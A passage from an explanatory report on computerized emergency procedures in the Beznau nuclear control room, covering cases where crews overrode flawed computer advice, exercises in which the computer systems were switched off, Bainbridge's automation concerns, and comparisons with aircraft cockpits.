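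Crews got better at this during the week. One supervisor stopped reading out steps and instead told the crew what was wrong, how they would deal with it and what they were trying to achieve at that moment. The supervisor and operators both thought this worked better. But talking had become a separate task that people had to remember to do, and the plant had not yet settled its rules on what a supervisor should announce.

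### When the procedure was wrong

Roth and O'Hara saw three cases in which the computer's advice did not suit the situation. In one, the computer indicated that the conditions for stopping the emergency cooling pumps were not met, because a measurement had to be "stable or increasing" and was falling slightly. The crew could see that the measurement was falling only because the plant was cooling down, so they overrode the advice and stopped the pumps.

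In another, the crew were not supposed to cool the reactor system by more than 55 degrees in an hour. The computer averaged the cooling over the previous hour, and its advice was to cool the system further. The operators refused because a graph showed it was already cooling at more than 60 degrees an hour. Both figures can be right. For example, if the temperature had been steady for 40 minutes and had then fallen at 60 degrees an hour for 20 minutes, it would have fallen only 20 degrees over the hour.

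The remaining case began with a faulty sensor, which made it look as if the reactor was still producing nuclear power after it should have shut down. The button for the next step was replaced by one that opened the procedure for that emergency. The supervisor seems to have pressed it without noticing the change, and later remembered the computer changing procedures by itself, which it could not do. The crew realised the mistake when they reached an instruction in the new procedure to add boron to the coolant to suppress the nuclear reaction. This looks like a small mode error, since clicking to continue out of habit now had a different result.

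All three crews recovered, and in two cases someone other than the supervisor noticed the problem. The training instructor knew of other crews that had followed the advice to cool the reactor faster, advice the instructor considered wrong. Roth had found in earlier research that paper procedures can mislead people too. But a computer applies a rule literally, and a supervisor who has not worked through the step may be less likely to question the answer.

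Bainbridge had recommended that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow. Beznau's system displayed its logic step by step, but operators saw little point in reading it. They assumed it was correct and preferred to compare the result with the alarms, the graphs and the old panel. This was sensible, and it caught problems that a review of the logic would have missed, such as the faulty sensor. But this check requires independent instruments, which a plant loses if it removes the old panel and feeds every screen from the same computer.

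### Losing the computer

In one exercise for each crew, the instructors switched off all the new systems at the tenth step of the first procedure. The supervisor had to find the right place in the paper version, and the operators had to call out readings again. All five crews did this smoothly. They said they missed the graphs most, followed by the computer-based procedures.

Roth and O'Hara acknowledge that this result may not apply to operators who have worked mainly with computers, so it may not contradict Bainbridge's warning about displays that disappear in an emergency as much as it seems to. She was worried about operators who were highly practised with computer displays, while these crews had used paper for years and the new procedures for less than a week. The accident was also simple, and the computer failed early, before the crew had moved through several procedures.

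Bainbridge saw the same problem in the first automated plants, where former manual operators were relying on their old skills. If a plant tests its backup when it installs a computer, the operators in the test are the ones who need the computer least. Beznau's managers planned to have operators switch to paper once in every training period, and operators supported this. One said that the paper version was harder to use and that new operators especially needed to practise it.

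Drawing on memory research, Bainbridge also suggested that people might learn less about a process if a display presents it so clearly that they hardly have to think. The same question arose at Beznau about computerized procedures. A supervisor who works out each step on paper learns why the steps come in that order, and panel operators learn it from hearing the steps read aloud. Roth and O'Hara did not know whether crews trained only on the computer would learn it as well. They could not settle this by studying five crews in their first week, particularly as they took no numerical measures of performance and the software still had faults.

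The three NRC reports also overlap, so they do not confirm one another independently. O'Hara and colleagues used the Beznau observations and the Halden alarm experiment as part of their evidence on finding displays. O'Hara's team also drew on visits to seven other plants and facilities, and operators in several industries disliked searching for displays.

### Control rooms and cockpits

A control-room crew often has more time than pilots. At Bangalore, the pilots discovered their mistake ten seconds before impact, while the operators at Milford Haven had more than four hours between the storm and the explosion. But Bainbridge gave a pressurised water reactor as an example of a process that can fail faster than an aircraft, within a few seconds. Engineers dealt with such failures as she recommended, by making the first response automatic. At Beznau, the reactor shut down and the safety systems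 started without any action by the crew, who then had minutes to check the result and choose a procedure.

The crew is also larger. An airliner usually has two pilots who look at much the same displays, so both can overlook the same instrument. Beznau had at least four people using different sources of information, and the shift engineer arrived about ten minutes into an accident with a fresh view of it. This helped crews catch bad advice from the computer, but only when they told one another what they knew. Pilots have standard callouts for this, whereas Beznau's supervisors were still working out what to say.

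Operators can also shut many plants down, an advantage over pilots, who have to keep flying until they land. But a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so the crew has to keep cooling it. Shutting down is also expensive, and at Milford Haven people kept the unit running when they should have stopped it.

Glass cockpits have produced more mode errors, partly because pilots give so many instructions through a computer. At Beznau, the screens only displayed information, and operators controlled the plant with ordinary switches. Where the controls are also on the screens, an operator may use the same mouse to open a display and to start a pump. O'Hara and colleagues warn that the operator could then start equipment by accident, or mistake one display for another and operate the wrong pump.
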